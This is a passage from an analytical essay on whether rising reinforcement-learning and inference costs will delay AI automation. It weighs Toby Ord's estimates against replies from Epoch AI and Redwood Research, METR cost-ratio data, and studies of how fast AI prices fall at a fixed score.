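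OpenAI's data on o3's training fit the same pattern. Across o1 and o3, RL compute rose by four orders of magnitude and the score on another version of AIME rose from about 26 to 88 percent. Ord also compared finished models. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's scores. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 was similar on tests of software engineering and science, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute. But Ord assumes that increase, so this comparison adds little evidence.

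The low returns didn't matter much at first, because RL was such a small part of training. If RL uses 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total by less than a tenth. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI presented with Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached that point, and Ord thought the other leading developers were not far off. He expected one more tenfold increase, or perhaps a hundredfold, without a large rise in total training compute. After that, developers who wanted better results from more compute would mostly have to use it for inference.

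He also estimated that an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more RL. This is his least reliable number. He started from estimates that 100 times more training compute is equivalent to about 1,000 times more inference compute, and squared the 1,000. If the right figure were 300 instead of 1,000, the result would be 90,000.

### How much the reinforcement-learning figures can bear

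Jean-Stanislas Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* in February 2026. He accepts much of Ord's argument. He agrees that when a model can solve a task with more inference compute, this often seems more efficient than more RL, that RL makes new tasks possible largely by making longer outputs useful, and that harder tasks often need more steps anyway. But he disputes how long the high costs will last, since prices are falling quickly, and whether returns to RL are as poor as Ord says.

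On the returns, Denain objects that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, that there were few data points, and that slopes often depend on details outsiders can't see. Ord had already largely dealt with the missing numbers. His longer version from November 2025, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reproduces a copy of the o1 graphs with relative compute marked on the axes, and it confirms the factor of 100. The o3 data also extend the range. But all these data come from one company's early reasoning models, mostly on one kind of mathematics problem.

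Denain's best point is that a better training method can change the slope. He cites Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who ran more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments and fitted the results with an S-curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the score after C units of RL compute, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. The training method affected both A and B. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Denain notes that the slope of the paper's best method was more than twice that of GRPO, a widely used method. If OpenAI could also double its slope, it would need only 100 times more RL to match 100 times more inference, and the penalty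 Ord describes would disappear.

We don't know whether it could. The experiments were far smaller than OpenAI's training runs, and OpenAI may have started with something better than GRPO. On the other hand, Denain thinks OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the cost. Khatri and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 12,288 tokens in most of their runs, and scores still rose substantially. Outputs may have grown longer within that limit, but RL can evidently produce gains without ever-longer reasoning.

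It also matters where on the curve we measure the slope. Differentiating the formula gives:

dR / d ln C = B (R − R₀)(A − R) / (A − R₀)

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) explains that the slope of the RL score curve is close to zero at the start and near the ceiling, and largest halfway between. Ord's reading of 33 to 66 percent probably comes from near the middle, where RL looks best, so the stretch he chose isn't unfavourable to RL. But a low slope near the ceiling of one test doesn't mean that further RL is useless, since it may still help on harder problems.

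Forecasts over many orders of magnitude are even less reliable. Khatri and colleagues predicted the result of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its first 50,000 GPU-hours, which is impressive but extrapolates by only a factor of two. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that fitted curves predicted results later in training better for some mixes of training problems, and some tested subjects, than for others. We can't predict the effect of a millionfold increase in compute from these results.

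Ord conceded a point in the LessWrong discussion of *How well does RL scale*. He had suggested that RL scales badly because a model learns so little from each attempt, often just whether the final answer was right. A commenter, Jacob, replied that a constant disadvantage would shift the curve sideways without making it flatter. Ord agreed, and they concluded that growing output length was part of the explanation. When DeepSeek trained its R1 model, its answers grew longer roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows as the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. That alone would halve the slope, though developers could avoid some of the effect by controlling output length. Jacob guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would take roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL, well below Ord's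 figure of a million.

Another commenter thought Ord had missed the main purpose of RL, which is to raise the level at which extra inference stops helping. Cheng and colleagues' results partly support this. In mathematics, RL usually raised the share of problems a model solved on its first attempt but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a puzzle the original model rarely solved, RL raised the first share from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and the second from 34 to 51 percent. The model was fairly small, but the tail consists of tasks like this, where success is rare to begin with.

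Ord answered that developers pay for RL during training, but buyers then pay for the longer reasoning at every use, so RL can make a task possible without making it cheap. This part of his argument holds despite the doubts about the 10,000 figure, and Denain more or less accepts it.

### From possible to affordable

High costs only delay automation if buyers won't pay them. The second commenter expected that they would, because a model that can do longer tasks is worth more. Ord doubted it. Many consumers pay around $1 a day for AI, and he thought most of them would pay no more than about $10 in the near future. If the next big advance took 1,000 times more inference, the same use would cost $1,000 a day. He allowed that some industries, most likely coding, might pay 100 or 1,000 times more for a somewhat more intelligent system, but he was sceptical. Some customers do pay more. In an interview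 with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Ord took OpenAI's introduction of a tier at ten times the price as a sign that people would no longer all have access to the same AI.

For full automation, I think the commenter is right about what buyers would pay, at least where AI replaces hired labour.

 An employer who pays a person $6,000 for a week's work would pay nearly as much for an AI that did it equally well, whatever the price of a chatbot subscription. What matters then is the cost ratio when AI first manages a task, and how quickly it falls. Ord assumes that efficiency improves by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. If human wages stay the same, the wait is:

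years until AI matches the human price = log₁₀(cost ratio) / 0.5

A task that AI first completes at ten times the human price becomes affordable after two years. At 100 times the human price it takes four years, and at 1,000 times it takes six. Four years is longer than Davidson's median estimate of three years for AI to go from 20 to 100 percent of tasks. On this view, AI could be able to do every task people do years before it is cheap enough to be worth using for the last of them.

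The wait would also grow if Ord is right that hourly costs rise with each generation. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost ratio on newly possible tasks doubled every year. Each year's new tasks would then take about seven months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. If the ratio stayed the same across generations, the delay would be constant, and if it started below 1, there would be no delay.

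Ord thinks cheaper tokens won't be enough for tasks far beyond a model's time horizon unless time horizons also grow. RL is one way to lengthen them, but Ord notes that it works mainly where a program can check the result and developers care enough to train for it. Many of the last tasks to be automated may not meet these conditions. For example, developers can't easily train a model on a task whose outcome takes years to arrive.

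## The case that running costs rise only with the size of the task

Ord's argument requires agents to cost more for each hour of human work they replace. Rising total costs alone don't show this, because agents now take on much longer tasks than they used to. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who objected to Ord's method, built his own argument on this point in *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2026.

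### Bigger tasks or worse value

Models may use more compute per task because the tasks are bigger, in which case a person would also charge more for them. The ratio of a model's cost to a person's rises only if models use more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same task.

Ord draws the same distinction. A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested checking whether costs double faster than time horizons do. Ord and Greenblatt disagree about what this test would show.

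Greenblatt pictures a chart with budget on the horizontal axis and time horizon on the vertical axis, both logarithmic. People follow a straight line with a slope of 1, as on METR's chart. He expects a model to start on a roughly parallel line at a lower cost, then bend away from it at some task length, after which each further gain takes more and more compute. A better model's curve sits a little further to the left and stays straight up to longer task lengths.

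The chart is easier to read when the horizontal axis shows cost as a share of the human price. The straight stretch then becomes vertical, because the model does increasingly long tasks at the same cost ratio. Greenblatt uses the term "inference scaling" only for gains that come from moving right on this chart. These gains are limited because an employer can go from paying 1 percent of the human price to paying 100 percent only once. The next model can bring further gains by extending the vertical stretch again.

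He suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the repeatable kind. His curves used invented data, so they illustrate the claim but are not evidence for it. He allowed for exceptions, such as AI systems' gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. He thought some of the main advances there were probably in making good use of much more compute relative to the human cost.

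Inference cost could plausibly rise in proportion to task length over some range, because longer tasks involve more work. A model that writes a program has to output at least the code. A model could in principle answer a maths problem with one token if the answer is a number, but Greenblatt expects compute to grow roughly in line with human time even for these problems. This fits AISI's finding that token use on the cheapest successful runs grew slightly more slowly than human time.

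What happens after the bend depends on the work. On some tasks the horizon may stop growing however much a buyer spends. Where answers are easy to check, as with formal proofs or making a program run faster, Greenblatt expects extra compute to keep helping, but at a poor rate. He suggests that 8 times the compute might double the horizon. Since 8 is 2 cubed, the cost of running the model then grows as the cube of task length, T:

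AI cost ∝ T³

human cost ∝ T

cost ratio ∝ T²

Past the bend, each doubling of task length quadruples the cost ratio. If a model works at 3 percent of the human price up to the bend, it reaches the full human price on tasks about 5.8 times longer, because the ratio has to rise about 33-fold and 5.8 squared is about 33. With a bend at four hours, people would be cheaper on anything over about 23 hours. So on Greenblatt's view no single model is cheap at everything, and Greenblatt and Ord agree about what happens near a model's limit. They disagree about whether the next model will move the bend far enough that nobody has to pay those prices for long.

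Another reader objected that cost may rise in proportion to task length only when someone has already specified the task. An engineer on a four-hour job makes dozens of small decisions using what she knows about the code, the users and her colleagues, and often has to work out what the job is. An agent without that knowledge tries many more wrong approaches. If so, cost starts to rise faster than task length at shorter lengths in ordinary work than on a benchmark.

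### The cost ratio in METR's data

Later in the same debate, an analyst tested the idea on METR's public data. For each successful run, the analyst calculated:

cost ratio = (tokens used × average price per token) / human cost of the same task

METR records only the total tokens in a run, not how many the model read and how many it wrote. The analyst therefore used the simple average of the input and output prices listed by OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. This assumes that agents read as many tokens as they write. Agents usually read much more than they write, and reading is cheaper, so the method probably overstates most costs. Its estimates were reasonably close on the few tasks where METR had recorded the exact cost.

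The analyst estimated the cost at the edge of each model's ability from the tasks that model had completed that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as its 50 percent time horizon. For a model with a two-hour horizon, that means tasks of about 95 to 155 minutes. The median ratio of model cost to human cost was roughly 3 percent for the leading models. At $120 an hour, the human rate Ord read off METR's chart, that is about $7 for a two-hour task.

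The ratio didn't rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours, and the result was the same with narrower and wider bands of task length. For the same model, longer successes cost less per hour than shorter ones. The analyst attributed this to selection, because the long tasks that models manage are probably the ones that happen to be cheap.

The analyst also asked how fast horizons would have grown if buyers had refused to pay more than a small share of the human price. An attempt then counts only if it succeeds and costs less than the cap:

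P(success within the cap) = P(success) × P(cost is below the cap, given success)

As tasks get longer, success becomes rarer but successes are more likely to be affordable, so the analyst fitted a separate curve to each probability. The affordable time horizon is the longest task length at which the product of the two probabilities is at least 50 percent. For example, if a model completes 60 percent of three-hour tasks and 90 percent of those successes are cheap enough, the product is 54 percent, so three hours is within its affordable horizon.

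Since 2024, horizons have doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at a quarter, an eighth or even 1/32 of the human cost. For 80 percent reliability, the range was 2.8 to 3.1 months. A cap shortens the horizon at any given date, but a cap that halves it puts buyers only about three months behind those with no spending limit. That lag is far shorter than the two to six years Ord's assumptions imply for tasks that initially cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as a human.

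The strictest caps also removed some models from the calculation. Expensive models were presumably the most likely to be removed, so the trend at 1/32 is partly a trend among cheap models. Enough recent models remained to show that progress was possible at low cost, though some advances may still have been expensive.

Compute can also rise while the ratio in dollars stays constant. If a dollar buys 40 percent more computation each year, a model that costs the same per hour of human work as one from a year earlier uses 40 percent more computation per hour of that work. The study is good evidence about when buyers can afford AI, but weaker evidence about how many FLOP the hardest tasks will take.

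### How the study explains Ord's higher figures

Ord used some of the same organisation's data and got hourly costs of up to $350. The analyst attributes this to Ord dividing the cost of one set of tasks by the length of another.

METR ran each model with a fixed token budget. To estimate what the model would have achieved with less money, METR counted every run that had not finished within the smaller budget as a failure. The cost axis of its chart therefore shows a cap on what the agent may spend on any single task. Ord divided this cap by the time horizon the model reached under it. Most tasks near the horizon cost much less than the cap, and the runs that need all of it are often on much longer tasks.

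GPT-5 succeeded on tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a spending cap of more than $10 to reach a time horizon in that range. METR calculates the horizon by fitting a curve to results on tasks of every length, so a few successes on long tasks can raise it. Above $10, most of the improvement came from tasks of 4 to 16 hours, which lifted GPT-5's horizon from about 2 hours towards 3.5, its value in METR's updated data. The analyst argues that Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours.

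For a typical length of 1.5 hours, a $10 cap implies $6.70 an hour, while the median success cost $0.86 an hour. Across all the models, Ord's method gave $5 to $59 an hour, which was 9 to 64 times the median cost of successes near the horizon. An error that varies this much could easily hide a trend or create one. Even the highest of these figures is half the $120 an hour that people charged. Ord's own numbers for GPT-5 and o3 were higher, partly because he based them on o1's prices.

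The analyst is right that a cap isn't a typical cost, which removes most of the support for Ord's claim that the best agents already cost as much as people on METR's tasks. But a median doesn't show what the most expensive successes cost, and those matter most for the hardest tasks. GPT-5's horizon wouldn't have passed two hours if METR had stopped every run at $10. A better estimate for such tasks would divide each task's cost by its length. A four-hour task that costs $10 works out at $2.50 an hour, or 2 percent of the human price, so even an expensive success may be cheap for the length of the task.

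### What failed runs add to the cost

A buyer also pays for failed runs, so if a model succeeds half the time and its failures cost as much as its successes, a ratio of 3 percent becomes 6 percent. Failures can cost more than successes, because a stuck agent may keep going until its budget runs out. When the analyst included failed runs, the median ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failures were also expensive, and barely changed for most other models. The analyst still found no upward trend.

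That answers part of the objection, but the median cost of all runs is the cost of a typical attempt, not the cost per success. The results at the 80 percent horizon answer the objection better, because models complete most tasks of that length, so the successes can't all be unusually easy ones. Cost ratios there stayed well below 1 and showed no upward trend, although o1-preview and o1 were noticeably more expensive than the rest.

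The analyst suggests that companies could limit what they spend on each attempt and retry the failures. How well this works depends on why the attempts fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so a few retries would have let GPT-5 complete about two thirds of these tasks, leaving a third for people.

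Some of that last third may still be affordable. With a perfect checker, an attempt that costs 3 percent of the human price is worth repeating as long as it succeeds more than 3 percent of the time. Six runs are far too few to tell whether it does. If each run had a 3 percent chance of success, all six would fail about 83 percent of the time, and even at 10 percent, all six would fail about half the time. At 10 percent, GPT-5 might complete the task for about 30 percent of the human price on average. But if the chance is one in a thousand, a success would cost about 30 times the human price.

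The 3 percent figure can't be used to distinguish between these tasks, because a task that no model has solved has no successful run to measure. But tasks that earlier models couldn't solve often became cheap. Nearly all models in 2024 were unable to complete four-hour tasks, and later models that completed them usually did so at a small fraction of the human cost. This supports Greenblatt's view, but it covers only the tasks that later models completed, and those still unsolved at each length may be difficult for other reasons. Greenblatt concedes that the first AI with human-level intelligence may cost more than human labour, but expects cheap versions soon afterwards.

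### Time horizons in late 2026

Models have since become capable of much harder tasks than those in METR's older data. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, and acknowledged that relatively few were too hard for the newest models. By May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also began to affect the results more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' time horizons, and some fell by as much as 20 percent.

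In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At $120 an hour, a person would charge $4,800 for a task that takes a 40-hour week, and at a cost ratio of 3 percent, a model would do it for $144. The cost study can't establish that the ratio holds for tasks that long, because its models had time horizons of a few hours and most of its tasks took less than a working day.

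There is also a statistical reason to be careful about extending the flat trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard tasks of different lengths were for 26 AI models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. As models improved through that range, they could take on work that cost ten times as much when people did it but was not much harder for the models, which would have helped to keep their cost ratios down. The models with horizons above 30 minutes are a better guide to the future, but there are fewer of them.

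Errors in the human times matter less, because the ratio of AI cost to human cost starts so low. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower time horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size in the human cost would move a 3 percent ratio to between 1.3 and 7 percent. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, which would make AI look slightly cheaper still. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

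The cost ratio may need a larger correction for experience. METR mostly times skilled contractors who are new to the project, and compares their speed to a new hire's. An employee who knows the code might finish in a fifth of the time. The ratio against that employee would be 15 percent instead of 3 percent, which is still a large saving.

### Work that is harder to check

Most of METR's older tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR calls them much "cleaner" than most paid work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

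Figures from inside AI companies suggest a very large difference between horizons based on benchmarks and those based on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. He reports that at 80 percent reliability, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure for the same model, which was about 12 minutes, and 41 times longer than Google's, which was about 9 minutes. The comparison is indirect because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on an index that combines many tests. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses.

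Models' short time horizons on real work make it doubtful that METR's trend can predict when automation will happen, but they don't show that successes are expensive. A model may fail at messy work however much is spent on running it, or it may do the work cheaply when given enough context. These results don't undermine Greenblatt's distinction, but they greatly narrow the range of tasks for which anyone has measured a cost ratio.

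METR's newer tests include some work that depends on judgement. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its capabilities index. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

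On work like this, checking the output may cost more than the compute. If an attempt costs 3 percent of the human price and an expert's review of it adds 10 percent, each success costs 26 percent of the human price when half the attempts succeed, but 130 percent when only a tenth do. Even if the compute were free, the latter figure would fall only to 100 percent.

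## The case that high initial prices fall quickly

Ord and Greenblatt disagree about what AI costs when it first manages a task. Denain, in his reply to Ord for Epoch AI, argued that this initial price hardly matters because it won't last. He pointed out that Ord used models that were the best available when they were released, and that such a sample can't show how much cheaper the same work becomes later. Measuring that requires tracking the price at fixed performance, which is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given score.

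### Why the same work gets cheaper

The price of an attempt is a product of four things:

price of an attempt = tokens × chip time per token × cost of chip time × markup

The markup is the seller's price divided by its cost. Because the terms multiply, halving all four makes an attempt 16 times cheaper.

Chip time per token depends mainly on how many parameters the model uses for each token, and smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. In distillation, a developer has a large model write out solutions to many problems and trains a small model to imitate them. Developers can also divide a model into sections, called experts, and have it use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which is built this way, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token (Du, 2026, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*). Its compute per token is therefore about an eighteenth of what it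 would be if every parameter were active.

Better serving software gets more tokens out of the same model and chips. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all together, which is faster than generating them one by one. Other methods store the model's weights at lower precision or compress the cache it keeps of the text so far.

Models have also learned to use fewer tokens. Denain gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic trained to reason much more briefly than Claude Sonnet 3.7. He adds that models are getting better at reasoning without writing out the steps. That may take larger models, though, so a higher cost per token could offset some of the savings from using fewer tokens.

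Chips improve more slowly. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that their performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, better chips alone would take more than 11 years to make a task 100 times cheaper.

Finally, competition can force sellers to accept thinner margins. When DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in early 2025, it charged $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du takes this as proof that o1's price reflected market power rather than cost. Some of it surely did, but R1 may also have been much cheaper to run. Thinner margins help buyers, but *Photons = Tokens* (2026) points out that they don't reduce the energy a model uses. They don't reduce its FLOP either, so a forecast of the compute needed for automation should exclude price drops caused by thinner margins.

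### How fast prices fall at a fixed score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They took old token prices from archived web pages, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks. These were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) and SWE-bench Verified (real software problems). They then fitted this equation:

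log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, score / (1 − score). It accounts for each further point being harder to gain near 100 percent. β₂ gives the yearly change in price for models with the same score. The main analysis leaves out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since few buyers would choose it.

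Prices fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the science questions and 11.7 on the maths. The software figure was 4.7, but it is based on 13 data points and its 90 percent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so prices there may not have fallen. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the results as a fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

To isolate algorithms, they repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which anyone can download and serve. Competition should keep the price of these models close to the cost of running them. Dividing their price trend by the improvement in chips leaves the contribution of algorithms, and whatever the open models can't account for may be thinner margins on the others. The yearly factors multiply to give the total:

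| Cause | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Thinner margins (the remainder) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

"Algorithms" here covers everything technical apart from chips, including distillation and shorter reasoning. The remainder is less certain, because companies that keep their models private may also have had better methods. In an earlier LessWrong post, Gundlach and colleagues noted that competition stops lowering prices once margins are thin, while technical progress can continue. If so, the threefold figure is a better guide to the long run than the total.

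The threefold figure also depends on the choice of models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the price of a given science score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, which is slower than better chips alone would produce. They suggest that many developers were aiming for speed or for abilities the benchmark doesn't test. The narrower sample is more relevant here because an employer with a particular task wants the cheapest model that can do it. But progress is much slower for the typical model than for the cheapest capable one.

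Prices fell fastest for high scores. On GPQA Diamond, they fell 31-fold a year in the top score band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. This gives some support to the view that the first price of a hard task is temporary. The declines may also be fastest soon after a model first reaches a score, before anyone has tried to reach it cheaply, and slow down later.

### Why record scores keep getting more expensive

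In the same data, the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can hold because the price falls for a fixed score, while each new record is a higher score. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of inference becoming ten times cheaper while a one-point improvement requires 100 times as much inference. The new record then costs ten times as much as the old one.

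Suppose the price of reaching any given score falls fivefold each year, and next year's record costs 3 times as much as this year's. At this year's prices, next year's record would cost 15 times as much as the current one. At the upper ends of both ranges, with a tenfold yearly fall in the price of a given score and an 18-fold rise in the cost of the record, it would cost 180 times as much.

Some progress on benchmarks therefore comes from spending more. Among the best-value models, GPQA Diamond scores rose by 1.30 logits a year, but by only 0.68 at a constant cost, so about half of the improvement accompanied higher spending. On the maths benchmark, holding cost constant reduced the rate only from 2.6 to 2.2. These are correlations, and they are not robust. Among the seven models that set a record on GPQA Diamond, allowing for cost made no difference to the trend.

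When the cost of a record score on a fixed exam rises, so does its ratio to a human expert's fee for answering the questions, because the fee stays about the same. This seems to support Ord, although the amounts are small. In early 2025, o3 cost about 30 cents a question on GPQA Diamond by Epoch AI's estimate, far less than an expert would charge. The cost ratios in METR's data are more relevant to paid work, and they didn't rise.

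### Estimates from less than 2 to 900 times a year

In 2025, Epoch AI reported that the price of a given level of performance was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. The top of the range comes from only four models. GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024, and by that December a small Microsoft model, Phi 4, matched its science score for $0.12. That is a roughly 60-fold fall in seven months, and Epoch AI reached about 900-fold by fitting a line through the four models and extending it to a full year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were also the most recent and might not last.

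These were prices per token, but what matters to buyers is the price of an answer. If tokens become 50 times cheaper but the new model writes ten times as many, an answer is only five times cheaper. Reasoning models have greatly increased token use, and Gundlach and colleagues cite this as one reason their estimates of the price decline are so much lower. They also used more models and left out the first years of the market.

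Token use can also fall. Denain compares two models that scored about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens at its high reasoning setting. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million at its low setting. Token use fell nearly ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was nearly three times as expensive. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year, which is at the lower end of Denain's rough estimate of 5 to 10 times a year.

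The newest estimate shows a faster decline. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a study with Luke Emberson for Epoch AI, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. A summary of the work, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), explains that the study looked for the cheapest way to reach each score at each date. The cost fell about four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing did.

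Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, reports that scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 a question with o3 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. The price fell roughly 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year. This is the study's best-known example, but the drop was unusually large. At the study's average rate, the price would have fallen about 47-fold over the same period.

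*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford study, estimates a much slower decline. It measures AI prices the way statisticians measure computer prices when they calculate inflation. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a single capability scale built from many benchmarks, and estimated how the price per token changed for models of equal capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40 percent a year, or a factor of 1.7. Other reasonable methods gave declines of between 29 and 59 percent a year.

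Zhu's and Roodman's estimates differ partly because Zhu's index tracks the whole market, while Roodman follows the cheapest way to reach a given score. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because even the price of the cheapest tokens from fairly capable models fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year in Zhu's data. The rest probably comes from shorter answers and from the particular scores that each study follows. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but couldn't tell whether it rose or fell, because the token counts all came from the summer of 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's list of cheapest options.

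Zhu shows that sellers rarely change the price of a model already on the market. The price index falls when a better model arrives at a similar price, so the decline comes in jumps. Two months in 2025 account for half of the total decline, and the index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026.

Prices of the most expensive models have not fallen steadily. According to Du, the 318 models on one marketplace in March 2026 cost between $0.01 and $150 per million input tokens. Prices of cheap models had been halving every 1.1 years, while those of flagship models followed no clear trend. This is partly because Du defines a flagship as any model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model that drops below $5 no longer counts as one. Still, the result agrees with Zhu's finding that new models cost about as much as the ones they surpass, so buyers who always want the best model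 shouldn't expect to pay less.

### How long a high first price delays automation

Denain imagines that the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model charges $50,000 for it. At a tenfold fall each year, the price would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If a person would do the job for $500, the cost ratio starts at 100. The earlier formula for the wait used Ord's assumed rate, but it works for any rate of decline:

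years to parity = ln(cost ratio) / ln(r)

Here r is the factor by which the price falls each year. The wait is 2.0 years if r is 10, 2.9 years if it is 5 and 4.2 years if it is 3. Ord's rate is close to the slowest of these. It roughly matches the decline that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms alone, which leaves almost nothing for better chips or lower profit margins. At Zhu's rate of 1.7, the wait would be nine years, but that rate measures average token prices, not the price of the cheapest way to do a job.

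We can compare such a delay with the effective FLOP gap by estimating how much effective training compute will grow during the delay. If it grows by 0.5 OOM a year, a delay of 2.0 to 4.2 years is equivalent to about 1 to 2 OOMs of extra gap.

Recent growth has been much faster. Epoch AI estimates that physical compute in the largest language-model training runs has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOM a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every six to eight months. A threefold yearly gain, near the low end of those estimates, adds another 0.5 OOM, for a total of 1.2 OOMs a year.

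| Yearly fall in price | Years to parity from a cost ratio of 100 | Extra gap at 0.5 OOM a year | Extra gap at 1.2 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 1.8 | 0.9 OOM | 2.2 OOMs |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 1.0 OOM | 2.4 OOMs |
| 5-fold | 2.9 | 1.4 OOMs | 3.4 OOMs |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 2.1 OOMs | 5.0 OOMs |

Some estimates of algorithmic progress are far higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the training compute needed to match an existing capability fell by 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. But matching a capability is easier than reaching it first, partly because a developer can train on the leader's outputs. The effective FLOP gap concerns the first AI to perform all tasks, so the earlier, lower estimate is better to use.

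The last column shows how much the largest training run will have grown by the time the task is worth automating. It doesn't mean that the task itself needs 100 or 100,000 times more compute. The two rates are also linked, because larger training runs produce the models used to train small ones. If the growth of training slowed to 0.5 OOM a year, prices would probably fall more slowly too, so it may be safer to use a pair of rates from the same period. If compute grows by 1.2 OOMs and prices fall 13-fold each year, every factor of ten in the first cost ratio adds about one OOM to the gap.

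High initial prices could delay both ends of Davidson's gap. If tasks near the 20 percent mark also started at 100 times the human price, both ends would move by the same amount and the gap's width wouldn't change. The gap widens only if the last tasks start at a higher multiple of the human price than the earlier ones.

That could happen gradually, as in the earlier example of a first cost ratio that doubles every year. If the ratio grows by a factor of s a year instead, and starts above 1, then:

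increase in the wait, per year = ln(s) / ln(r)

If s is 3 and r is 10, each year's new tasks take about six months longer to become worth paying for than the previous year's. If s is 18 and r is 5, they take 1.8 years longer, and the gap between what AI can do and what is worth paying it to do grows quickly. Both values of s assume that the cost of record benchmark scores approximates the cost of newly possible work, but METR's tasks suggest an s close to 1.

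### What could slow the decline

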